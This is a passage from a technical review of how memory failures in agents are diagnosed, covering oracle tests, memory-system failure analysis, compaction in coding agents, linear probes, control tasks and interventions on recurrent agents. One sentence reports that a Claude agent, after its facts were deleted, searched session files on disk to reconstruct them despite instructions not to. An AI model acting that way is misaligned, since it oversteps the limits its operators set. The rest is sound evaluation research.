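The best oracle result was 54.6% and the best result without the graph was 22.4%, but different models produced them. For the same model, the graph raised accuracy from 15.3% to 54.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 20.3% to 53.7% with GPT-5.1. Newer models may do better in both conditions. The effect of the graph varied greatly with the type of question:

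| Question | Best model with the case file | Best model with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two conflicting sources is right | 27.8% | 88.9% |
| Which conclusions fail when evidence is withdrawn | 18.2% | 81.8% |
| How a chain of evidence fits together | 18.2% | 77.3% |
| What would have happened on another timeline | 23.5% | 41.2% |
| Which events satisfy a set of time limits | 20.0% | 33.3% |
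| Simple facts about order and time | 35.3% | 23.5% |

Arya attributes the large gaps in the first three rows mainly to retrieval, meaning the models' failure to find the relevant evidence. But the models given the case file averaged only 14.8% with the whole file in their input, so they had not lost any evidence in the way a forgetful agent loses a cue. The graph also reduced the reasoning the models had to do, because it made the connections between facts explicit. The oracle models read more tokens per question than the models given the prose version, so the graph did not help by shortening the input.

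A separate analysis supports the same conclusion. Some systems searched the case file and gave the model only selected excerpts. When the excerpts included all the evidence needed for a question, the model was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 1.3% when some evidence was missing. Finding the evidence helped, but even with all of it, the model got about four in five answers wrong. The comparison isn't controlled, because questions whose evidence is easy to find may also be easier to answer.

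The clearest reasoning failures in RECON are those that remain when the model is given the graph. On questions about chains of evidence, oracle accuracy fell from 100% for chains of three or four steps to 50% for chains of ten. Forgetting an earlier part of the case can't explain this decline, since the complete graph was in the input. But longer chains also require the model to pick out more entries from a long text, so some of the decline may come from failing to find evidence rather than failing to combine it.

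The last row of the RECON table shows that an oracle can make a task harder. The models did worse on simple questions about time when they received the graph, which Arya attributes to narrative details that the graph leaves out. So when a score falls after an experimenter supplies information, the agent may be able to use that information but lack something else that the replacement removed.

### Finding where a fact was lost

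An oracle condition can show that memory failed without showing at which step. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines the separate steps inside four memory systems for language models (Mem0, A-MEM, SimpleMem and StructMem). These systems condense a conversation, store the result, and later retrieve a few entries that seem relevant to a new question.

One test conversation mentions that a man called Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation. Later, the model has to say whether he would draw one after meditating. For each fact that the answer requires, a second language model checks the following points in order:

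1. Is there any trace of the fact in the store? If not, this is a storage failure.
2. Does the stored version keep the important details? If it says only that Sylas draws maps, this is a summary failure.
3. Did the system retrieve the fact for this question? If not, this is a retrieval failure.
4. Did the answering model use the fact correctly? If not, this is a reasoning failure.

The tests contain 692 graded questions in five sets. Two sets ask about behaviour that depends on a condition, as in the Sylas example. The other three cover several preferences that are all true at once, details about named people, and chains of linked habits. Garg and colleagues used GPT-5 mini both to answer the questions and to classify the errors. They checked 364 of its classifications by hand and agreed with 98.4% of them.

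None of the four systems was best at everything. StructMem, which stores facts as a network of relations, did well on causal questions but very badly when it had to recall several preferences together. Mem0 showed the opposite pattern. Retrieving more memories or using a stronger language model made little difference and sometimes lowered the score. A bigger memory therefore does little to help a system that dropped an important condition before storing the fact.

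These checks locate a fault by inspecting the store, without supplying the missing fact to see whether the answer improves. They also label each fact with only its earliest fault, so if the summary left out the negotiation, they can't show whether the system would have retrieved the complete fact or whether the model would have used it correctly. An experimenter could find out by putting the full sentence back into the store and asking again, then putting it directly into the prompt. If the model answered correctly only when the sentence was in the prompt, that would point to a retrieval failure as well as a faulty summary.

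Storage and summary failures are also hard to separate completely. Most of these systems condense and store a conversation in a single operation, so the experimenter sees only what ends up in memory. If a system garbles a fact and then writes nothing, Garg and colleagues count this as a storage failure by convention.

Reasoning failures were infrequent in MemFail, whereas in RECON most answers were wrong even when the model had all the evidence. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the answer in MemFail usually follows almost directly from the right memories, while RECON's questions can require many steps after the model has the evidence. The share of failures that a benchmark attributes to memory therefore depends partly on how much reasoning its questions require once the agent has the right memories.

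### Facts that survive outside the conversation

*Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026) tracks what happens to facts when a language-model agent works for longer than its input window allows. Coding agents often handle this limit by *compaction*, in which a model summarizes the conversation when it gets too long and the agent continues from the summary instead of the full text. If the summary omits a fact, that fact is no longer in the agent's input, much as the cue in a T-maze is gone after the first step.

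In the experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to inspect 64 files of a large software project. At the start, it read a file containing ten made-up facts, such as a code for freezing new releases and a deadline for undoing a change. Saha then deleted that file so the agent couldn't read it again. The input window was small enough to force repeated compactions.

When the facts existed only in the conversation, they disappeared at the first compaction and were absent from 106 of 108 summaries. By the last phase, the agent was searching the session files on disk to reconstruct them, despite instructions not to. In the other version, a program kept the ten facts in a separate store and inserted them into the agent's input after every compaction. They arrived all 138 times, even though the final summary contained none of them.

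The first result shows that the facts were lost during summarization. The second shows that an external store can reliably return them to the input. To show that the restored facts also influenced decisions, the experiment would need choices that depended on them, such as whether to release the software during the freeze. Each version was also a single long session with one small model, so the 108 compactions are not independent tests.

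In another part of the study, Claude Sonnet 5 had to add a feature to the same software project. Before one run, Saha put four relevant notes into the store and gave the agent tools for searching it, but the agent made no memory calls in 114 turns. In two other runs, the program automatically inserted notes from the same store, and the agent then used the memory tools too. These runs took 95 and 102 turns.

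All 12 graded runs passed the software tests, including those without a memory system. By Tao and colleagues' standard, this task therefore had no gap in success for memory to close. The automatic notes may have saved some work, but Saha acknowledges that comparing two runs with one is not enough to tell.

A search tool also makes remembering more like the active T-maze, because the agent has to take an extra action to get the stored fact. It may never take that action, even if it would use the fact correctly. An experimenter should therefore record how often the agent searches its memory, just as they would record how often it visits the cue in the maze.

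In PraxisMemBench's main experiment, the memory systems searched at set points. In a second version, the assistant had to decide when to search, and its requests were vaguer. With the more advanced memory systems, it searched at least once in only 57.3% of sessions on average. Success in tool sessions fell from 37.88% to 23.00% with PraxisMem and from 19.12% to 8.33% with MemOS.

When the assistant was given the correct memories, its success rate hardly changed between the two versions, from 83.90% to 82.93%, so the vaguer requests were evidently not much harder to carry out. They could still have made it harder to recognise that a search was needed or to choose good search terms. Running the vague requests with searches at set points would show how much of the fall came from searches the assistant never made.

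## Reading the cue from the agent's internal state

Supplying the cue shows whether an agent can use it, but not whether the agent still had it in memory beforehand. To find out, an experimenter can look in the agent's internal state. In an LSTM this state is an unlabeled list of numbers, so the experimenter trains a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the cue from the whole list. If the probe is right on episodes it wasn't trained on, the state still contains information about the cue. It is harder to tell whether the agent learned to keep that information and whether it uses it.

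### How to build a probe

For a cued T-maze, the procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the trained agent so that it stops learning, and run it for a few hundred episodes.
2. At every step after the cue disappears, record the internal state h, which cue the agent saw, and how many steps ago it saw it.
3. Divide the episodes into training, validation and test sets, keeping all the steps of an episode in the same set.
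4. Train the probe on the training episodes. A *linear* probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in h and converts it into a probability, P(left | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The validation episodes help the experimenter choose settings, such as how strongly to penalise large weights.
5. Score the probe on the test episodes separately for each delay, and plot the score against the delay.

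Splitting by episode matters because neighbouring steps in an episode have nearly identical states and the same cue. If one step were in the training set and its neighbour in the test set, the probe could succeed by recognising the episode.

Plain accuracy is misleading when one cue is more common. If 90 of 100 test episodes have the left cue, a probe that always predicts "left" is right 90% of the time. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the accuracy on left-cue episodes and the accuracy on right-cue episodes, so this probe scores (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%. The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen left-cue state gets a higher "left" score than a randomly chosen right-cue state. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on the score threshold for predicting "left". If every left-cue state scored 0.4 and every right-cue state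 0.3, the AUC would be 1, but a probe that predicted "left" only above 0.5 would have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

Suppose an agent sees the cue but chooses randomly at the junction. If the probe performs at chance from the first step, the cue may never have entered the agent's state. If its score starts near 1 and falls to chance along the corridor, the cue has probably faded, or later input has overwritten it. If the score is still near 1 at the junction, the agent's state still contains the cue, but the agent isn't acting on it.

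### Agents that guess while the cue is still readable

In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) found what looks like this last pattern. They used MemoryS13, a version of the MiniGrid object-matching maze in which the agent chooses at a junction at the end of a corridor. A correct choice earns 1 point. The agent sees only a 3 × 3 area, so it may have to search for the first object, which is the cue.

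The researchers trained six types of agent with and without an *exploration bonus*, a small extra reward for reaching unfamiliar observations. One of their two bonuses, E3B, is

b = φ(o)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(o)

Here φ(o) is a list of numbers describing the current observation o, and C is a matrix that accumulates these descriptions over the episode. The bonus is large when the observation is unlike earlier ones. In a simplified case where every observation has its own entry in φ and C starts as the identity matrix, the bonus is 1 the first time an observation appears, ½ the second time and ⅓ the third. The researchers rescaled the bonus, multiplied it by 0.03 and added it to the reward. The other bonus, NovelD, rewards the agent for moving to an observation that has been rarer in training than the one it left, but only the first time the agent visits the new observation in an episode.

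Neither bonus uses the agent's memory, so neither can remind it of the cue. They change which actions are rewarded and may also change which policy is best. The table gives average success over ten agents of each type, trained for 20 million steps. An agent counts as having learned the task if its success rate late in training exceeds 0.6.

| Network | Success without a bonus | Success with E3B | Learned without a bonus | Learned with E3B |
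|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| LSTM | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| RetNet | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.76 | 0.97 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| No memory | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Without a bonus, the GRU, LSTM and RetNet agents did no better than guessing. The E3B bonus raised their success rates by 0.42 to 0.48. Agents without memory never did better than guessing, so the successful agents must have used their memory. Mamba-2's success rate fell with the bonus, but the drop could be due to chance, and its agents reached a steady 75% success sooner, after a median of 1.3 million steps instead of 5.3 million.

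One possible explanation is that the bonus gave the agents more varied experience, which helped them learn to store the cue. To test this, Malegaonkar and colleagues fitted linear probes to GRU, LSTM and GatedDeltaNet agents, using 200 episodes for each agent and a 70/15/15 split. The probes could already read the cue from agents trained without a bonus, with an AUC of 0.928 for the GRU and 0.876 for the LSTM. The AUC stayed high as the agents moved down the corridor. The E3B bonus raised it by only 0.048 for the GRU and 0.086 for the LSTM, and made no difference for GatedDeltaNet.

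The GRU and LSTM agents had therefore not lost the cue, even though none of the ten agents of either type learned the task without a bonus. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that the agents struggled to use the memory rather than to form it. This is still a memory failure, but not a failure to retain the cue. The researchers didn't probe RetNet, so its failure could have a different cause.

An agent may also fail because it seldom sees the cue. A probe score for steps after the cue was visible leaves out the episodes in which the agent never saw it. In a version of the maze with a 7 × 7 view, which makes the cue trivial to see, average success without a bonus was 0.69 for the GRU and 0.76 for the LSTM, so finding the cue was probably part of the problem. E3B still raised both to 0.96, so the agents probably had other difficulties too. The comparison isn't perfect, because a wider view also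 shows the agent more of the junction.

### Why an untrained network can pass the test

A recurrent network doesn't need any training to carry a cue. At every step it computes its new state from the old state and the latest observation, and it does this even when its weights are random. Imagine a single unit that keeps 90% of its value at each step and adds the new input. One cue adds 1 to the unit and the other subtracts 1. If the next 50 observations are the same in both cases, the two values end up differing by

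2 × 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.01

The difference is small, but a probe can give it a large weight and tell the cues apart every time. In a real task, later observations vary between episodes and can hide this difference. But a network with many units holds many different mixtures of its past inputs, and the probe can search for a weighted sum in which the cue stands out. Researchers call a random network used in this way a *reservoir*.

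Malegaonkar and colleagues tested for this effect by probing networks with random initial weights in MemoryS13, and the AUC was between 0.94 and 1.00. The GRU and LSTM agents scored below that range when trained without a bonus and within it, at about 0.98 and 0.96, when trained with E3B. A high score here is therefore not evidence that an agent has learned to remember. The probe also couldn't have detected much improvement from the bonus, because the score was close to its maximum before any training.

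These untrained networks can carry the cue without being able to use it to choose a branch. The probe learns from 140 episodes in which every state is labeled with the correct answer. The agent has to find a similar weighted sum using only a reward at the end of the episode, and it needs to visit the cue often enough to learn the connection. The result still supports the weaker conclusion that the cue remained in the agents' states, so forgetting doesn't explain their failure.

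Two other controls worked as intended in MemoryS13, but neither can detect the reservoir effect. For the shuffled-label control, the researchers assigned the answers at random and refitted the probes. The scores were close to 0.50, so the procedure wasn't leaking answers from the training set into the test set. Across all the environments, only three of 36 fits differed from 0.50 by more than 0.08, and all three were below it. The observation-only control used only the current view to predict the cue and scored 0.53, so the information came from the network's state rather than from the screen. An untrained network passes both controls because its state does contain the cue.

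The test set has only 30 episodes, 15 per cent of the 200, which also limits how much these scores can show. If a probe made one independent guess per episode, its accuracy would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which is as large as the biggest difference between agents with and without the bonus. The researchers probed only two agents for each combination of network, task and bonus, and describe the results as directional.

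### Six predictions made in advance

Malegaonkar and colleagues also probed agents in MysteryPath, where an untrained network didn't already give a near-perfect score. The agent must follow an invisible path to a visible goal. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode, so it helps to remember which squares were safe. The probe predicted whether a neighbouring square the agent had already tried was on the path.

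Before fitting any probes, the researchers wrote down six predictions:

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| In MysteryPath with reward only at the goal, E3B makes the path easier to read | Wrong: AUC changed by −0.031 for the GRU, −0.051 for the LSTM and +0.016 for GatedDeltaNet |
| That increase is largest for GatedDeltaNet | Right about the order, but there was no real increase |
| In MysteryPath with a reward for each step of progress, E3B does not make the path easier to read | Right |
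| In MemoryS13, E3B makes the cue easier to read | Not testable, because untrained networks already scored 0.94 to 1.00 |
| The current observation alone gives a score at chance | Right in MemoryS13 (0.53), wrong in MysteryPath (0.58) |
| Agents with higher probe scores succeed more often | Not testable, because the correlation came from differences between the environments |

The observation-only check failed because MysteryPath visibly marks the squares the agent has tried. The last prediction failed because the researchers had pooled agents from different tasks. If one task has both higher probe scores and higher success rates than another, pooling produces a correlation even when probe scores and success are unrelated within each task.

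The failure of the first prediction is the most informative. The E3B bonus raised GatedDeltaNet's success in MysteryPath from 0.17 to 0.63, but the path was hardly any easier to read from its state. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that the bonus changed where the agents went rather than how well they stored what they found. But the probe may have missed an improvement in memory. The successful GatedDeltaNet agents must have been remembering something useful, since agents without memory scored 0.00 with the same bonus. They may have stored the path in a form that a linear probe can't read, or stored the next move rather than a fact about each square.

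The rewards in MysteryPath also had a large effect on behaviour. With a penalty of 1/128 of a point for each step off the path, every type of agent ended with a success rate of 0.00. The agents had learned to stay on squares they knew to be safe, and those with no bonus never reached the goal in 20 million steps. Because those agents never experienced the reward, their failure doesn't show whether they could remember the path or assign credit for finding it. Either bonus got the agents with memory exploring again, even though NovelD's bonus per step was only about 0.3 times the size of the penalty.

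Frequent rewards helped only when the agents earned them for progress along the path. With 0.1 points for each step of progress, GatedDeltaNet reached 0.67 without a bonus. When the agents instead earned small rewards for returning to familiar squares, no network with memory exceeded 0.07.

In a third task, TinyReproduce, the agent sees ten symbols in a fixed order and has to repeat them backwards. Its actions can't change what it sees, and neither bonus made a substantial difference. The GRU and LSTM succeeded about 90% of the time, but RetNet always failed. Each symbol is one of four, so the sequence contains 20 bits, while the left-right cue in MemoryS13 contains only one. RetNet did well on MemoryS13 with a bonus, so success with such a cue is poor evidence that a network can remember more information.

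### Information about the whole situation

A probe for the cue tests whether the agent's internal state encodes one bit. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, measured how much that state contains about the agent's whole situation by comparing it with the *belief*, the probability of each possible situation given the agent's observations and actions so far. In Bakker's T-maze, the belief always puts all the probability on one situation, because the history determines the agent's position and the goal's side.

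The researchers trained five types of recurrent network by Q-learning in corridors of length 50 and 100. During training, they estimated the *mutual information* between the network's state and the belief, which is how many bits knowing one reveals about the other. They made the estimate with a separate neural network, which could detect nonlinear relationships that a linear probe would miss.

Mutual information and return rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.82 at length 50 and 0.53 at length 100. At both lengths, no network reached the best return with less than about 5 bits. This threshold doesn't show that the network needed the cue, however. The maze of length 50 has 51 positions before the final turn and two possible goal sides, so the belief contains at most

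log₂(51 × 2) = log₂ 51 + 1 ≈ 5.67 + 1 = 6.67 bits

Only one of those bits is the cue. A network that forgot the cue could still have up to 5.67 bits from tracking its position. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, so if the estimate is accurate, they had at least 0.8 bits of information about the cue.

The rise during training is also better evidence of learning than a single high score at the end. Some of the rise could come from changes in behaviour, because an agent that stays near the start has few positions to keep track of. Lambrechts and colleagues checked this by measuring the same networks while the agent moved partly or completely at random. Mutual information still rose during training, though it was lower when the movements were more random.

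They also added randomly changing variables that were irrelevant to the goal. A GRU's information about these variables fell during training while its information about the maze rose, so it was evidently learning to filter its input. With four such variables, though, it still had more information about them than about the maze at the end of training. A network's state can contain a lot of information that doesn't affect its choices. To find out which information does, an experimenter has to change the state, as Shchendrigin and colleagues did in their ablations of the ALER agent.

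### Whether the probe is doing the work

Researchers who study language models have the same difficulty interpreting probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn almost any task from a state that preserves the model's input. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the internal states of the language model ELMo. They then gave each word a fixed random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Hewitt and Liang call this a *control task*, and define *selectivity* as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

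| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the neural network probe is much better at memorising arbitrary labels, so that probe's accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

To match Hewitt and Liang's task more closely, a maze experiment should give a random label to something that recurs across episodes, such as each position in the corridor. If every episode gets its own random label, the probe can't memorise the labels of the test episodes, so even a very powerful probe will score at chance. This is a good check for leaks, but it doesn't measure how much the probe can memorise.

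*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unlike real language, because the best solution is to memorise the labels and guess the most common one for new words. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new probing method was the least selective when measured with the control task but the most selective when measured by comparison with randomly initialised models. The two checks also gave different results in MemoryS13, where the shuffled-label control showed no problem but the untrained networks revealed a serious one. It is therefore safer to use both.

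### Position and nonlinear codes

A probe can decode the cue from something that is only correlated with it. If an agent keeps to one side of the corridor as a reminder, any record of its position, heading or last move would reveal the cue, even if the network kept nothing else. An observation-only probe would expose this if the wall were in view, because it could decode the cue too, but not if the network worked out its position from earlier moves. Holding the agent still during the delay, as Stepleton and colleagues did, avoids most of this problem.

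If the agent can move freely, the experimenter can restrict comparisons to states with the same position and heading. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for language models. Its probes predict which states from a model's chain of reasoning will lead to success when inserted elsewhere. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position in the chain. The control therefore shuffles the success labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average AUC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so their predictions depended on more than position. In a maze, the experimenter would shuffle the left and right labels among states from the same square. If the probe did no better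 with the real labels, it had probably been relying on the agent's position.

A low score can also mislead, because a linear probe can miss information in a more complicated form. For example, a unit might be +1 on even steps and −1 on odd steps after a left cue, and the reverse after a right cue. Its value and the step number together always identify the cue. But a single linear probe for all steps would have an AUC of 0.5, because each value is equally common after both cues. Fitting a separate probe for each delay would solve this problem. Other cases would need a nonlinear probe, and the experimenter would have to check that it wasn't just memorising its training data.

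A nonlinear probe doesn't always find more than a linear one. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, tried to predict from a language model's internal state whether an agent was about to need information that was no longer in its input. A linear probe had an AUC of 0.765 and a small neural network had 0.763. Observable details such as the length of the conversation gave 0.549, so the state contained more than a record of how long the task had lasted. They claim to predict when memory is needed, but don't claim that the agent's behaviour depends on the information the probe uses.

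### Lost information and changed encoding

A probe that works in one condition may fail in another even though the information is still there. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with simulated drones in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*. An LSTM agent flies towards a destination while avoiding ten other aircraft. It sees the destination for five steps at a time, then loses sight of it for 40. In some flights, a supervisor takes over the steering for 10 or 20 steps. The agent's network keeps updating its state meanwhile, but the observations come from manoeuvres the agent didn't choose.

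The researchers ran each flight twice from the same starting conditions, once with an interruption and once without. They fitted linear probes to the agent's internal states from 250 uninterrupted flights and tested them on 250 others. A probe scores 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. The probes recovered the drone's current position with scores of 0.80 to 0.86. Scores for its past position and distance from the nearest aircraft were 0.72 to 0.84 at ten steps earlier and 0.55 to 0.64 at 30 steps earlier, so the agent's memory evidently fades gradually.

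If these probes do worse after an interruption, the agent may have lost information, or its state may represent the same information differently. Training a new probe on interrupted flights can separate the two. Suppose the original probe scores 0.80 on uninterrupted flights and 0.50 on interrupted ones, while the new probe scores 0.75 on other interrupted flights. Only 0.05 of the 0.30 drop looks like lost information. The other 0.25 comes from applying the original probe to states it doesn't fit.

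Conrad and colleagues used two measures to deal with this mismatch. One subtracts an estimate of the error it causes, and the other scores each condition with its own probe. Even with the correction, most variables were harder to read after an interruption. The largest and most consistent drops were for the agent's next action and for past events. Current facts were less affected, probably because new observations helped the agent recover them. They caution that a corrected drop doesn't prove the information is gone, since it may have changed into a form that a linear probe can't read.

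T-maze experiments can have the same problem. A probe trained on short corridors could fail in long ones because the network has lost the cue, or because it represents the cue differently after many steps. The experimenter should fit a new probe to the long corridors before concluding that the agent has forgotten.

In the drone experiment, larger drops in readability were associated with more failures. Conrad and colleagues split the interrupted flights into four equal groups by the size of the corrected drop. The share of flights that failed even though their uninterrupted twins succeeded rose from 39% in the group with the smallest drops to 54% in the group with the largest. The link remained after the researchers accounted for how far the interruption had pushed the drone off course, its heading error and its distance from the nearest aircraft. Some other effect of the interruption could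 still have caused both the drop and the failure. In a more direct test, the researchers inserted the memory from an interrupted flight into its uninterrupted twin, which increased the rate of later collisions by 4.6%.

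## Altering the internal state to test whether the cue is used

A cue can remain readable in an agent's state after it stops being relevant. Shchendrigin and colleagues ran their ALER agents through chains of 20 T-mazes in which each new cue cancels the one before. At the junctions, linear probes decoded the current cue perfectly from the policy's input. They also decoded the previous cue with 98% accuracy, even with a separate probe fitted for each value of the current cue so that the current cue couldn't help predict the previous one. The probe scores are therefore nearly the same for both cues, although only the current one should affect the turn.

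An *intervention* can test whether the agent uses its memory of the cue. It deliberately changes the agent's state to see whether its choices change too. Randomizing the cue in the maze is already an intervention in one sense, so if an agent turns correctly nearly every time, the cue must influence the turn. But the influence could pass through something other than the memory that the probe examined, such as a habit of walking beside the left wall after a left cue.

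If an agent always sees the cue and always makes a turn but is right only half the time, it isn't using the cue, and the experimenter doesn't need an intervention to show this. Interventions are more useful when an agent succeeds at least some of the time, or succeeds in short corridors but not in long ones.

### Erasing, swapping and blocking

One intervention erases the cue from the agent's state and leaves as much of the rest as possible:

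1. Record the state h at the same point in many episodes and train a linear probe to tell left cues from right ones. The probe's weights w give a direction along which the two groups of states differ.
2. Remove that direction from every state: h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w.
3. Train a new probe on the altered states, remove its direction too, and repeat until no probe does better than guessing.
4. Run the agent again, making the same removals at every step from that point to the junction, and count the correct turns.

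For example, if h = (2, 1) and w = (3, 4), then w · h = 10 and ‖w‖² = 25, so h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The probe's weighted sum is now 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, and it would be 0 for any other state treated the same way.

A swap replaces the cue instead of removing it. The experimenter runs two episodes that differ only in the cue, pauses both at the same distance from the junction, copies the agent's whole internal state from the right-cue episode into the left-cue one, and lets the left-cue episode continue. With an LSTM, the experimenter has to copy both lists of numbers it keeps from step to step, because either could contain the cue.

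Blocking leaves the memory intact but stops it from reaching the part of the network that chooses the action. This is easiest in an agent with a separate memory store, where the experimenter can replace whatever the agent retrieves with zeros or an average. In a plain LSTM, the same numbers carry both the memory and the latest observation, so blocking them would also block the observation.

The table shows the expected share of correct turns for two agents that both succeed in the normal maze.

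| Intervention | Agent that uses the cue in its memory | Agent that carries the cue but steers by the nearest wall |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 100% | About 100% |
| Erase the cue | About 50% | About 100% |
| Insert a state from an episode with the same cue | About 100% | About 100% |
| Insert a state from an episode with the opposite cue | About 0% | About 100% |
| Block the memory | About 50% | About 100% |

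The most convincing evidence that the agent uses the stored cue is that it turns the wrong way every time after an opposite-cue swap. Disruption alone might make it guess or always turn the same way, but it would then still be right about half the time. The same-cue swap is the control. The inserted state comes from a real episode, so the network can produce it, but it may not fit its new surroundings. If success falls even when the cues match, the swap itself is disruptive.

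A swap can also help diagnose a failing agent. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10-step corridors and guesses in 50-step ones. The experimenter can save its state near the end of a short corridor and insert it near the end of a long one with the same cue. If the agent then turns correctly, its policy can use the cue, and the memory must have degraded on the way down the long corridor.

### What else an erasure removes

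In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used repeated erasure to test which grammatical information the language model BERT uses to predict words. They erased one property at a time from the model's final internal states, then measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Because any erasure might lower accuracy, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The model's accuracy was about 94% before any erasure.

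| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

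A probe identified where phrases start far more accurately than guessing, but erasing that information did not worsen word prediction. Erasing parts of speech lowered the word-prediction score by 32 points, compared with about 4 for erasing random directions, so the model evidently used parts of speech. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasure worsened word prediction, although six is a small number for a correlation.

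The large drop in the first row is weak evidence that BERT uses syntactic relations. Erasing them removed 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's state. Removing the same number of random dimensions did nearly as much damage, so most of the damage would have happened whatever those dimensions contained.

Elazar and colleagues also checked whether each erasure had removed more than its target. They gave the correct labels back to the model as extra input and retrained only the part that turns the final state into a word. Accuracy returned to 97.3% after erasing coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8% after erasing syntactic relations, so the second erasure had also removed other useful information. (The extra labels and training add 3 to 4 points even when nothing is missing, which is why a restored score can exceed 94%.) In a T-maze, the experimenter could erase the cue, show it again at the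 junction and retrain only the policy. If the agent still failed, the erasure might have damaged its record of where it was.

An erasure that changes nothing is also hard to interpret. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and a policy with several layers may still read the cue in a nonlinear form. The network may also rebuild what the experimenter removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points. A recurrent agent could similarly restore a cue if the experimenter erased it only once and left a copy in another part of the state. The erasure therefore has to cover every store and continue up to the junction.

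### The ALER agent and its mazes

Shchendrigin and colleagues blocked ALER's memory store to test whether ALER uses it. Part of their study uses the Rune T-Maze, a corridor ten steps long in which the agent sees a left or right cue only on the first step. Runes, which are markers that can change the cue's meaning, lie at random points along the corridor, and each possible rune is present with probability 0.8. The agent can't see its position. It earns 1 point for the correct turn, loses 1 for the wrong turn and loses 0.01 for every other step.

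An Invert rune reverses the required turn. ResetRules makes the original cue valid again, SkipNext cancels the next rune, and RepeatPrev repeats the last rune that took effect. NoOp does nothing. In the hardest version, an episode can contain one RepeatPrev, one SkipNext and one Invert in any order. If the cue is "left" and the agent crosses SkipNext, RepeatPrev and Invert in that order, SkipNext cancels RepeatPrev, Invert takes effect, and the agent has to turn right.

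ALER combines an LSTM with ten memory slots, each of which stores 256 numbers. At every step:

1. The LSTM updates its state h from the current observation.
2. The agent uses h to score how well each slot matches, adds random noise to the scores, and retrieves a vector r, usually almost entirely from the slot with the highest total.
3. A learned gate g, a list of 256 numbers between 0 and 1, mixes the two: z = g ⊙ r + (1 − g) ⊙ h.
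4. The policy, which has two hidden layers, chooses an action from z.
5. The agent writes a transformed copy of h into the slots, mostly into one of them, where it replaces the old content.

The retrieved vector never goes back into the LSTM, so blocking it can change what the LSTM remembers only by changing the agent's actions.

Probes showed that the slots store cues. In the chained mazes with corridors of 50 steps, probe accuracy on a new cue rose from 52% just before the first write to 99% just after it, and stayed between 94% and 99% to the end of the corridor. No slot seemed to have a fixed role, since which slot the agent mainly read or wrote had almost no statistical relationship with the cue or the agent's position. Wiping a single slot would therefore be a poor way to erase the cue.

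The gate changed more when the agent crossed a rune than at comparable steps without one. The average difference was small, at 0.02 to 0.04 per gate value, but it was positive in all three agents tested. This is consistent with the gate helping to apply the runes, but it doesn't show that the policy depends on the gate.

### Blocking what ALER retrieves

The researchers tested this dependence by replacing the learned gate with a constant while the trained agents ran new episodes. With a constant of 0, the policy receives only h. With a constant of 1, it receives only the retrieved vector, and with 0.5 it receives an equal mixture of the two. The table shows average success for three agents, with 300 episodes each, and the standard error across agents.

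| Gate | 20 chained mazes, 50 steps each | Rune T-Maze, Invert only | Rune T-Maze, hardest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.72 ± 0.14 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| 0: LSTM state only | 0.48 ± 0.29 | 0.83 ± 0.02 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |
| 0.5: equal mixture | 0.06 ± 0.06 | 0.45 ± 0.11 | 0.54 ± 0.13 |
| 1: retrieved vector only | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.26 ± 0.13 | 0.21 ± 0.11 |

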